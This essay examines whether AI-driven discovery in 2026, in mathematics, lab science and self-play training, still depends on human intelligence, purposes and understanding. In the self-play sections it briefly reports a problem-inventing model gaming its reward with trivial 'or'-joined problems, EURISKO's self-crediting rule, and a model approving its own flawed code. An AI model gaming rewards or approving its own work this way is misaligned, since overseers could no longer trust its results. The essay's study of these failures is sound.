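In 2026, AI mostly solved problems that mathematicians had already singled out. In July, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which states that any polynomial transformation that passes a certain simple test can be undone. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge thanked a colleague, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting the problem. A counterexample to this conjecture is much easier to check than a long proof. One calculates a single determinant to confirm that the transformation passes the test, then finds two points that it sends to the same place. Results found by machines therefore need not run to millions of lines.

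The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had solved the problem by constructing a flow that blows up under a smooth outside force. The official wording from 2000 allows such a force, so the people who wrote the problem had also decided that this version would count. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a stronger result with no outside force.

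OpenAI's announcement started a dispute over credit (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year with models from both companies, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. Willison writes that they then contacted OpenAI and learned that it had a team using a similar approach. Buckmaster and Alpöge had started from the basic idea of building blow-ups with a force, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the strategy for the later result, without a force, was among those experts expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution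 lies close to it. In this field, people had outlined the approach well before AI helped to complete the work.

In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, by Williams's count. Torres, citing the science magazine *Quanta*, gives the number as 377 and says most of these came from a single prompt. People therefore did little during the search, but this doesn't establish who or what drew up the list of problems. A program that worked through a published collection of open questions would still be using human choices. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote on 12 November that many of the results had not yet gone through all the tests that the Riemann proof later passed. McBurnett checked that the formal proofs were internally consistent, and says this required no understanding of any of them.

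### Experiments have no kernel

Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Laboratory science differs from both in how one checks an answer. A proof that passes a proof assistant's kernel is correct, and anyone can rerun the check in minutes. An experiment takes hours or weeks and uses up materials, and its result always needs some interpretation.

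In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The method mixes machinery taken from cells with nutrients and other chemicals. GPT-5 proposed batches of recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each produced, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. In six rounds it tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram.

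GPT-5 had more freedom than Adam because nobody restricted it to a single form of hypothesis. But people had still turned the problem into a search with a score. They chose a protein that is easy to measure because it glows green, and set cost per gram as the target. They also wrote a program to reject recipes that the robots could not carry out, and staff handled chemicals and improved the procedures. The measurements showed which recipe was cheapest for that protein. Finding out whether the same recipe works for other proteins takes further experiments.

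Checking is harder when the result is not a single number. In 2023 researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. Software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that the lab had made nothing new. The software had looked for compounds in which each kind of atom has its own fixed place. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials in which different kinds of atoms share the same places at random, which can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

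The A-Lab's mistake resembles the slip with Fermat's theorem, in that an automatic check can work as designed and still test something other than what people intended. In Lean, though, an expert can find such a slip by reading a statement and the definitions behind it. To find the A-Lab's mistake, Schoop and Palgrave had to know which alternatives a chemist would consider, including some missing from the software, and the laboratory had no equivalent of Lean's kernel.

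### Who did what

The table sets out who did each part of the work.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Where the method came from | Who searched | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | Its builders | Its builders | Adam | Adam's statistics, then people in the laboratory |
| Cheaper protein, February 2026 | OpenAI and Ginkgo | Known recipes, which GPT-5 varied | GPT-5, with robots | Measurements of protein |
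| Zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | Sumner set the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude ended up with a related problem | Papers by number theorists, which Claude combined | Claude | Claude, four mathematicians and Lean |
| Fermat's last theorem in Lean, September 2026 | A team at Anthropic | Existing proofs | Claude | Claude and Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge | Alpöge's analogy and Claude's chain of lifts | Claude, with Alpöge guiding it | Lean and other checkers, with people vetting the statement |

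By the end of 2026, some human contributions had shrunk to about a sentence. Sumner needed one sentence to start the search for zeros and a few more to keep it going, and the team that had Fermat's theorem formalised wrote one line of Lean. People no longer had to follow the steps of a formal proof to check it, but they still had to make sure that the statement was the right one.

A short request can rely on a lot of framing, though. The tiler pressed only five keys to enter 17 × 24, but she had first worked out what she needed to know. "The Riemann hypothesis" works as a request because mathematicians have defined the function, explained why its zeros matter and agreed on what would count as a proof. That work took them more than a century and a half, and Sumner could use all of it without being a mathematician. Reusing such framing takes almost no effort, which is why people had to do so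 little for each new result.

Two human contributions had not shrunk in this way. Alpöge brought years of preparation to the Riemann hypothesis and chose the direction in which Claude made its breakthrough, though a later model may not need such help. In the laboratory, people still built the equipment and decided what to measure, and with the A-Lab they also had to work out what the measurements meant.

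In the August run, Claude also did a little of the choosing. Nobody had asked it about the proportion of zeros on the line, but when the attempt on the main problem failed, it recognised that it had a result worth reporting and wrote a paper about it. Number theorists had already established that such a result was worth reporting, because they had been trying to raise that proportion for half a century.

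## Whether machines made and taught by people remain dependent on them

Claude recognised that its result about the zeta function was worth reporting, but it had learned what number theorists value from number theorists, and it built the result from their papers. Anyone who thinks human intelligence is necessary can generalise from this to an argument from origin. On this argument, whatever the machine finds is still human work, because engineers built the machine, other people wrote nearly all the text it learned from, and people made the discoveries it recombines.

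The claim that machines remain dependent on the people who made and taught them has some merit as a claim about credit. Klowden and Tao point out that a result found with AI may have hundreds or thousands of hidden contributors, including engineers who chose the training data and never dealt with the researcher. But Newton also learned his mathematics from books, and nobody credits the people who wrote them with the theory of gravity.

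### Two pupils

Two pupils may owe what they know to the same arithmetic teacher, yet only one may still depend on her. The first learns long division and can go on dividing after she retires. The other still needs her to mark every sum because he can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

For human intelligence to be structurally necessary, every possible machine would have to depend on people in the way the second pupil does. If research could carry on without people once the machines were running, progress would have needed human intelligence only to get started. A defender might reply that this is enough, since without people there would have been no machines. But human intelligence would then be necessary to future science in roughly the way that fish are necessary to physics, since physicists descend from fish but don't need them to do research. The same applies to Good's machines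 that design better machines, because people would have built only the first of them.

### Learning from one's own output

Klowden and Tao think the dependence continues. They argue that today's models rely on data and feedback from people rather than finding truth by dealing with the physical world. Making models less reliant on this labour would risk contaminating the common stock of information, and beyond some point the models would no longer be grounded in reality. They think mathematics may tolerate more contamination, because programs can check proofs, but that it isn't immune. Tao saw a mild case in an effort he helped start, which used AI tools to search for forgotten solutions to open problems and posted summaries of the searches on a website. The tools then treated the posted summaries as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything new.

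The best-known evidence for this worry comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the articles, they had the model write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on this artificial collection, had it write another one, and so on.

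The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original text in the training data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about who designed medieval church towers with text about something available in more than 100 languages. When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original text for each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

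Chance is part of the cause. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare bird, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the one before. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37 per cent. If none does, the bird is missing from the next model's training data, and no later model can recover it from its predecessors. Rare things disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse, and prove that in a simple case it ends with every model producing the same thing over and over. As with copied handaxes, the errors build up because nothing corrects them.

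But developers can keep the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, ran a similar experiment with simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but did as well as before or slightly better when the researchers kept all the old stories and added the new ones.

They also proved a version of this for linear models, which are much simpler. If new data replace the old, each generation adds one unit of error, so 100 generations add 100 units. If the data accumulate, the *i*th generation's data make up only 1/*i* of the total and add at most about 1/*i*² units. The total error is then at most about 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … units, a sum that stays below 1.65 however many generations there are.

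The "real" stories in this experiment came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models had learned from people, but a fixed record prevented the collapse without any new human writing. This considerably weakens Klowden and Tao's claim, at least as a claim about collapse.

A model can avoid collapse and still not improve. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. Repeated copying can also make data more orderly without making it more accurate. In the simple model of language learning in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, generations of learners can settle on a stable, well-structured set of data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the underlying reason, which is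 that a model is already the best possible imitator of its own output, so training on that output alone provides no signal for improvement. Any correction has to come from outside, but the paper argues that experiments and formal verification can supply it as well as human data can.

### Who marks the work

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to draw handwritten digits from only 500 images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own drawings. The digits degenerated without a checker, but when an outside checker threw out the bad ones, the drawings ended up looking about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that in the long run the learner's estimates converge on the checker's, including its errors. Unless the checker is unbiased,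 the early gains level off or even reverse.

If people are the only competent checkers in a field, machines in that field will keep needing them. Having the model check its own work doesn't solve this. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), models repeatedly wrote programs and retrained on a selection of them. Every model ended up worse than it began, whatever the method of selection. With outside filters, such as whether a program compiles, the programs still ran, and the decline was sometimes slower. When the main model judged its own programs with a yes or no, it approved a growing share of them while the share that were correct fell. An outside filter also helps little if it tests the wrong thing, since a program can compile and still do something useless.

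### Go without human games

In the board game Go, the rules determine who wins, so a program can learn without people grading its play. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was winning. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. The network then learned to predict the search's moves and the game's winner, which made the next search stronger.

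After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. To find out how much human examples helped, the team trained a network of the same design on expert games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences and then came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

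That goes a little far, because people designed the network and the search, and chose Go. But the network learned from no human examples, so that part of the argument from origin fails here. Its training still depended on the rules of Go, which people devised, but those rules need no upkeep and still decide every game long after those people died.

A Go program never has to come up with a new problem, because its goal is the same in every game. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence about machines' ability to find answers, but almost no evidence about their ability to frame problems.

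### Machines that set their own exercises

More recent systems do invent problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model play two roles, a proposer that sets programming exercises and a solver that attempts them:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it, say a program that doubles a number and adds 3, with the input 5.
2. Python, an ordinary programming language, runs the program and gets 13. It rejects the exercise if the program crashes, uses forbidden software or gives a different result the second time.
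3. The solver sees part of the exercise and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 13, or work out the program from examples such as 5 → 13 and 1 → 5.
4. Python checks the answer, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely in both roles.

The solver is rewarded for correct answers. The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. An exercise the solver gets right in two of eight tries therefore gives the proposer a reward of 0.75, and one it gets right in six gives 0.25. This pushes the proposer towards exercises the solver can only just manage.

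The best-studied version started from a model already trained on computer code. Its average score on standard tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on questions people collected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Several models trained on human-chosen mathematics questions still scored higher.

"Zero" refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and the researchers supplied Python, the three types of exercise, the instructions and the reward rule. They also gave it one example, a program that returns its input, though they say it could have started without one. The model did part of the framing by deciding what each problem was, but people decided which concepts to state it in and what counted as a solution. Premise 2 is therefore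 false of the individual exercises but still true of the types of exercise. The exercises were also only practice problems, whose answers nobody needed.

The check on the exercises was essential. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, built a similar system that initially got 14 per cent of its answers right. When only programs that ran and gave the same output twice could enter the training data, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without that filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under every reward they tried. Solvers rewarded for agreement settled on the same answer whether or not it was right. Rewarding correct answers also failed, because the training data filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous. The successful runs also stalled eventually, when fewer than 1 per cent of the proposed exercises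 still qualified. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, got further by tying the invented problems to ones the model had not yet solved. They started with 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean. For each unsolved one, the model invented an easier related problem and tried to prove both, and Lean checked the proofs. Of the 1,346 problems that ordinary training on the same list never solved, the new method solved almost 10 per cent, though it also ran for longer. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the list than one with 671 billion, but this comparison is less fair because the small model had eight tries at each problem in every round, while the large one had four in all.

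Left to itself over a long run, the part of the model that invented problems learned to game its reward. More than 80 per cent of its problems had long conclusions joined by "or". These problems were hard enough to score well but helped little with the real list. EURISKO's self-crediting rule had exploited Lenat's scores in much the same way. Bailey and colleagues prevented this with another copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each invented problem for relevance and clarity. But people had written the Guide's instructions, after reading many bad problems and working out what was wrong with them. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and the list of targets, the invented problems did not help.

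### What can replace the teacher

People made most of their contributions to these systems only once. Python, Lean's kernel and the rules of Go keep checking answers without the people who made them. The systems' reliance on people for the list of targets and the Guide's instructions looks more lasting. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will need a Guide that learns for itself which invented problems help, for example from whether the target is soon solved. That would remove one human contribution, but people would still supply the targets.

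Outside checks can replace human examples most completely in games, formal mathematics and some programming, where a machine can make any number of attempts and have each one checked reliably. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) extends the method to optimisation problems stated in ordinary words, using a standard optimisation program to calculate the right answer. In the laboratory, experiments provide the check. King writes that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world doesn't try to deceive whoever studies it. Experiments are slower than proofs, and the A-Lab's supposed new materials showed that someone has to interpret the results, but the physical world would still produce results if there were no people to read them.

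It is much harder to check whether a question is worth asking or a new concept is worth having. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systems working on their own often lack a reliable signal of what to learn from. A machine in that position can rely on people's opinions, and so remain dependent on them, or it can rely on its own, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, where it ended up approving without real scrutiny.

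People don't have an answer key for such questions either. Bailey and colleagues observe that humans routinely learn from problems they set themselves, even though they can check the answers only imperfectly. A machine that ran its own projects for years could learn from the results, as researchers do, though none of the systems above did this. It would still need a standard for judging whether a project had succeeded, and so far people have supplied that.

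## Whether progress requires human purposes and human understanding

Even if a machine learned to judge its own projects better than any scientist, two arguments that people are necessary would still apply, because neither depends on what machines can do. The argument from purpose is that "progress" means getting closer to something valued, and people do the valuing. The argument from understanding is that a result no person understands is not yet science, or not yet a proof.

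### Who wants the drug

Tan (2025) argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* that discovery without human judgment would have no purpose or worth, because people decide what to study and what counts as a breakthrough. Trees don't prioritise climate research, Tan writes, and bacteria don't try to understand evolution. Research is also largely a matter of allocating scarce money and attention. If AI wrote millions of papers, scientists might never notice the few that contained a breakthrough. Somebody has to select among them and be accountable for the selection, and Tan thinks that a machine can't be held accountable.

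Tan is right that a change counts as progress only by some standard. A new malaria drug is progress partly because people with malaria want to get well, and they needn't know any chemistry to want that. Their interest is necessary for the drug to count as progress, but it plays no part in finding the drug. It doesn't even have to be an intelligent interest, since a baby with malaria has just as much to gain. So the argument shows that human interests are necessary to progress by human standards, but not that human intelligence is necessary to the research.

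A defender of the argument from purpose could reply that wanting to get well is not a research question, and that someone has to work out which part of the parasite's life to attack. That is true, but whether a machine could frame the question depends on its abilities, and the argument was supposed to hold regardless of them.

Some mathematicians give a purer version of this reply. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, quotes Edward Huntington, who studied systems of axioms in the early twentieth century. Huntington wrote that the axioms of a certain algebra of logic allow only one answer to the question of what *a*(*b* ∨ *c*) equals, which is *ab* ∨ *ac*, but that nothing in the axioms requires anyone to ask. He attributed both the question and the choice of axioms to "human volition". Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*,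 similarly writes that AI may help to find promising questions but does not determine what mathematicians should regard as deep or interesting.

Huntington was right that logic doesn't determine which questions to pursue. But he was comparing people with axioms, which have no purposes. His point would hold equally well if the purposes came from something other than a person.

### Other beings' purposes

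Distemper is a viral disease that kills dogs, and a better vaccine against it is progress for dogs. If people disappeared and a machine went on improving and delivering the vaccine, fewer dogs would suffer, even with no one left to call that progress. A civilisation on another planet that cured its own diseases would be making progress too. Someone who denies this must be using "progress" to mean "progress for us". In that sense progress does require people, but only because they have to exist to benefit from it.

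Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, use a scheme that makes room for other purposes. They take it from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as five things:

- *L*, its language and concepts
- *S*, the statements it accepts
- *R*, the kinds of reasoning it accepts
- *Q*, the questions it considers important
- *M*, its standards and its views about what mathematics is for

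For Kitcher, progress is a rational change in the whole practice, and adding accepted statements is only part of it. His definition includes purposes through *Q*, the questions a practice treats as important, and *M*, its views about what mathematics is and how it should be done, but it doesn't require either to be human. Hadari and Koberda propose building communities of artificial mathematicians with different concepts and norms, to see which human ideas they would arrive at anyway. If one of these communities ignored our questions and pursued its own, we could still ask whether it was improving by its own standards.

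It is much less clear that such a community would have purposes of its own. The artificial mathematicians might only be acting on settings that Hadari and Koberda had chosen, as AlphaZero-style programs try to win at Go because people gave them the rules. Dogs certainly have interests, but they don't do science. At present, then, humans are the only beings known both to have purposes and to pursue them through research. This again shows only that human intelligence is historically central. It would be structurally necessary if there were a reason why no other being could ever do both.

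In her Live Science article, Buccella writes that science gets its legitimacy from human abilities, values and ways of living, and that full automation would turn it into a caricature. Scientists do settle many disagreements by standards they have worked out together. But part of a vaccine's legitimacy comes from the fact that vaccinated people fall ill less often, and that part would be the same if a machine had designed both the vaccine and the trial.

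### A proof that someone can follow

De Toffoli and Duede base their case on how mathematicians have used proofs. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. Others could then grasp the same ideas, which gave them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, each reader could check the proof alone. A proof therefore had to be intelligible and shareable.

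Published mathematical proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why they work anyway is that someone could, in principle, expand each of them into a formal proof. This makes the formal proof seem like the ideal and the readable one like a sketch of it. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ranking. If intelligibility is part of the ideal, the 17 million lines of Lean that Alpöge released for the Riemann hypothesis fall short of it. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

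The formal proof is easier to check independently than to understand. Someone who distrusts Alpöge and his employer can download the files and run a checker herself. She still has to trust the checker and her computer, but readers of ordinary papers also take a lot on trust. Moradifam points to the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians use without expecting any one person to hold the whole proof in mind. The main thing the Riemann proof lacked in November was an explanation.

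Other definitions of proof don't require an explanation. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) describes David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements ending with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones by a single rule: if *A* and "*A* implies *B*" are already on the list, *B* may be added. The definition doesn't mention a reader, so a list that meets it is a proof even if no one ever looks at it.

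Both definitions are coherent, and choosing between them doesn't change what mathematicians can do with the result. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a test for prime numbers that is sure to be right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised form, so Miller's test is now certain to work, even for someone who doesn't understand why the hypothesis holds. This makes little practical difference, since a test that doesn't need the hypothesis has existed since 2002. But if "proof" has the meaning De Toffoli and Duede want, we need another word for what made Miller's test certain.

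### Knowledge without a knower

In his 1967 lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Karl Popper distinguished physical things, states of mind, and a third category that contains theories, arguments and problems. He placed a person's knowledge in the second category and the contents of books in the third, and he held that those contents can count as knowledge even if nobody knows them.

His example was a set of logarithm tables calculated and printed by a computer. Libraries may find the volumes too cumbersome to use, and no one may ever look at most of the figures, but Popper thought each figure contained objective knowledge. De Prony's adders didn't need to understand their tables, so even a handmade table can contain much that nobody has in mind.

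Popper did set one condition, that somebody must be able in principle to understand the book, but that reader need not exist yet or be human. He imagined our libraries outlasting us and being useful to visitors from space, or to some other animal that had become civilised. His condition is much weaker than the one De Toffoli and Duede set.

He extended the idea to problems. He argued that people invented the counting numbers, but nobody decided that some of them would be prime. The primes followed from the invention, and so did questions about them, which people could then discover. If he is right, a machine that explored the consequences of our concepts could find real problems that no person had posed. It would still have to pick out the interesting ones, because the counting numbers also give rise to endless questions that nobody would care about.

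Someone can accept all this and still think unread knowledge has little value. Popper was describing what knowledge is, while De Toffoli and Duede are describing what mathematicians want from a proof.

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate computational methods that exceed their own abilities. The problem hardly arose in older science, because people did the work themselves with methods that suited them. Humphreys distinguished hybrid science, in which people and machines share the work, from fully automated science. The predicament belongs to hybrid science, where the machines' methods have to be partly accessible to people because people still take part. Fully automated science would not need methods adapted to human minds.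 On this analysis, science requires human understanding when humans take part in it, which is not evidence that science would stop without that understanding.

Humphreys called a process opaque to someone who doesn't know every step that matters to its justification, and essentially opaque if beings like that person could never know them all. The Riemann proof was opaque to everybody on the day it appeared. It was essentially opaque only if nobody could shorten it.

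### From 17 million lines to a lecture

That took five days. On 25 November 2026 Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 300,000 lines, which McBurnett calculates is roughly 58 times shorter than the original. A person who would need almost 24 years to read the original could read this version in about five months. Sernau's group also posted the 76,000-line edition, but intended the longer one for reading.

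Explanations in ordinary mathematical prose had already begun to appear. Michael Rubinstein posted 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 pages the day after that. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account. An illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the code.

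The atlas also makes it possible to say roughly how the proof works. Mathematicians compare a weighted sum over the primes up to *x* with a smooth formula. If all the relevant zeros lie on the line, where the real part is 1/2, the error grows roughly like *x*^0.5. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the error swing up and down by something like *x*^0.6. For *x* = 10¹², ignoring constant factors, that is about 16 million instead of one million. The proof then has three stages:

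1. Arithmetic shows that certain combinations of these sums never rise much above *x*^0.5 over very long stretches, such as from 10¹² to 10¹⁸, and that there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually break this limit, so there are none.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

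Specialists know arguments like those in the second and third stages well. The difficulty is in the first, which uses the long chains of theta lifts. Rubinstein's guide reduces the central inequality of that stage to 13 hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves an essential arithmetic bound unproved. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians could follow how the limit on the primes leads to the Riemann Hypothesis, but these written accounts still relied on the Lean code for the limit itself.

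McBurnett, who lists these efforts, says that AI also did much of the searching, cross-checking and drafting behind all of them. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote Rubinstein's guide at his direction, and Claude drafted Adriazola's. McBurnett also reports that within ten days a company called Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems, though the extension depends on three published theorems that it does not prove. People working with AI therefore seem able to build on a proof before anyone has fully explained it.

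Machines can explain proofs too, but human understanding still requires a person to read and grasp the explanation, even a perfect one. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They already had every reason to believe the theorem, and presumably came to learn why it is true.

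### Digesting proofs

Tao thinks mathematicians should now give more credit to this kind of work, which he calls proof digestion. He observes that solving a hard problem usually also produced a new technique, a group of people who understood it and students who learned it from them. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of progress toward these other goals. If machines produce solutions by the hundred, that number can rise without progress toward the others. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

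Tao therefore expands the goal in stages. Mathematicians want to solve problems, but also to verify the solutions and communicate them clearly. Other mathematicians then have to accept a result and use it in their own work. Finally, mathematicians rework the result in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof", and teach it to students. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the slowest, the most valuable, and the one that AI tools can do least to speed up.

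Tao also warns that a machine can make a proof too easy to read. When a person writes up an argument, the hard parts tend to show, perhaps through an apologetic remark or a lemma proved with unusual care, and readers learn from this where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled angrily through Jean Bourgain's papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought. Readers may learn less from a text in which every step looks equally easy.

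Tao mostly argues about what mathematicians should value, but he also considers what would happen without them. He points out that AI learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries rebuilding into good form. If nobody digests the new results, later machines may have worse material to learn from. This is a practical reason to think that progress needs digestion. But it needs *human* digestion only if the form that suits people is also the form that suits machines, and Venkatesh gives some reason to doubt that.

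His example is a competition problem that Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved. The task is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stays the same once *n* is large enough. The only answer is *a* = *b* = 1. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, for example, *n* = 5 gives 35 and 245, whose greatest common divisor is 35, while *n* = 6 gives 67 and 731, which have no common divisor above 1. The number *ab* + 1, here 7, divides both when *n* is 5, 11, 17 and so on, but not for the values in between.

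Venkatesh approached the problem as number theorists usually do, by looking at remainders after division by one prime at a time. Primes are attractive partly because school algebra still works with their remainders. With remainders after division by 7, for example, multiplying by 5 undoes multiplication by 3, since 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1. With 6 in place of 7, nothing undoes multiplication by 2. AlphaProof worked directly with remainders after division by *ab* + 1, which is usually not prime. Venkatesh suggests that people favour primes partly because doing so lets them reuse habits from school and saves mental effort, and there is no particular reason for a program with different limits to do the same.

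The two methods are close enough that a number theorist can easily translate between them, so the example shows only a small difference. If larger differences exist, the best proof for a machine may differ from the best proof for a person. Machines might then need to digest their own results, as people do, but Tao's argument doesn't show that people would have to do it for them.

### Verified but not understood

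In an October 2026 paper, Heidari and Mohseni ask how people should do science if AI is better at it. They argue that scientists may delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so. Accountable people must also still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Because AI may produce results faster than anyone can absorb them, one proposal is to separate *verified* findings, which have passed an accepted check, from *understood* ones, which people can also explain and defend. A paper reporting an AI-found result would have to state whether any human can explain why it holds, and later papers that relied on an unexplained result would have to say so. Funders would pay researchers to turn verified findings into understood ones, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm.

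If scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge, every correct new result is progress. Heidari and Mohseni follow the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who identifies progress with increased understanding, so they call an unexplained result only *potential* progress. On the first view, mathematics advanced when the checkers accepted the Riemann proof, while on the second it has advanced gradually since then, as people work through the explanations.

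Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time, since few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They reply that when scientists gave up a task in the past, specialists or toolmakers usually still understood it, and other people could question them. AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it, which makes the loss harder to reverse.

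Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for caring whether humans understand the research. Understanding is valuable in itself, it lets a society notice and correct failures, and a society can govern itself only if it understands what it is doing. Only the second reason implies that research would go wrong without human understanding. That reason is strong today, as the chemists who corrected the A-Lab's results showed, but they accept that it would be weaker if people could confirm independently that AI was reliable and shared their aims.

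The proposal's own exceptions also suggest that progress doesn't require human understanding. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and still use lithium that way, so the proposal allows people to use a treatment that trials have verified while others look for the explanation. In an extreme emergency, it would even let a democratic decision suspend the requirement of understanding during the research itself, which could bring a cure sooner only if human understanding isn't a precondition of finding one.

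### Writing a human into the rules

Some institutions formally require human involvement. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for US patents on a drinks container and a flashing beacon, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of both. The patent office refused, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. US patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that the word here means a human being. The judges said they did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention. They left open whether a person who invents something with AI's help can patent it.

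The US Patent and Trademark Office has since addressed that question. Its November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and makes inventorship depend on whether a person conceived the invention. Courts have long described conception as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in the inventor's mind. If no person formed such an idea because the AI came up with everything, the invention has no inventor and cannot be patented.

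The drinks container may still exist and work without a legally recognized inventor, because the rule requiring a human inventor only determines who can own an invention. Other countries have also treated the same machine differently. South Africa, which does not examine applications in depth, granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021. An Australian judge also accepted DABUS as an inventor that year, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2022. This variation between countries and courts would be odd if human inventorship were a fact about how inventions come into being.

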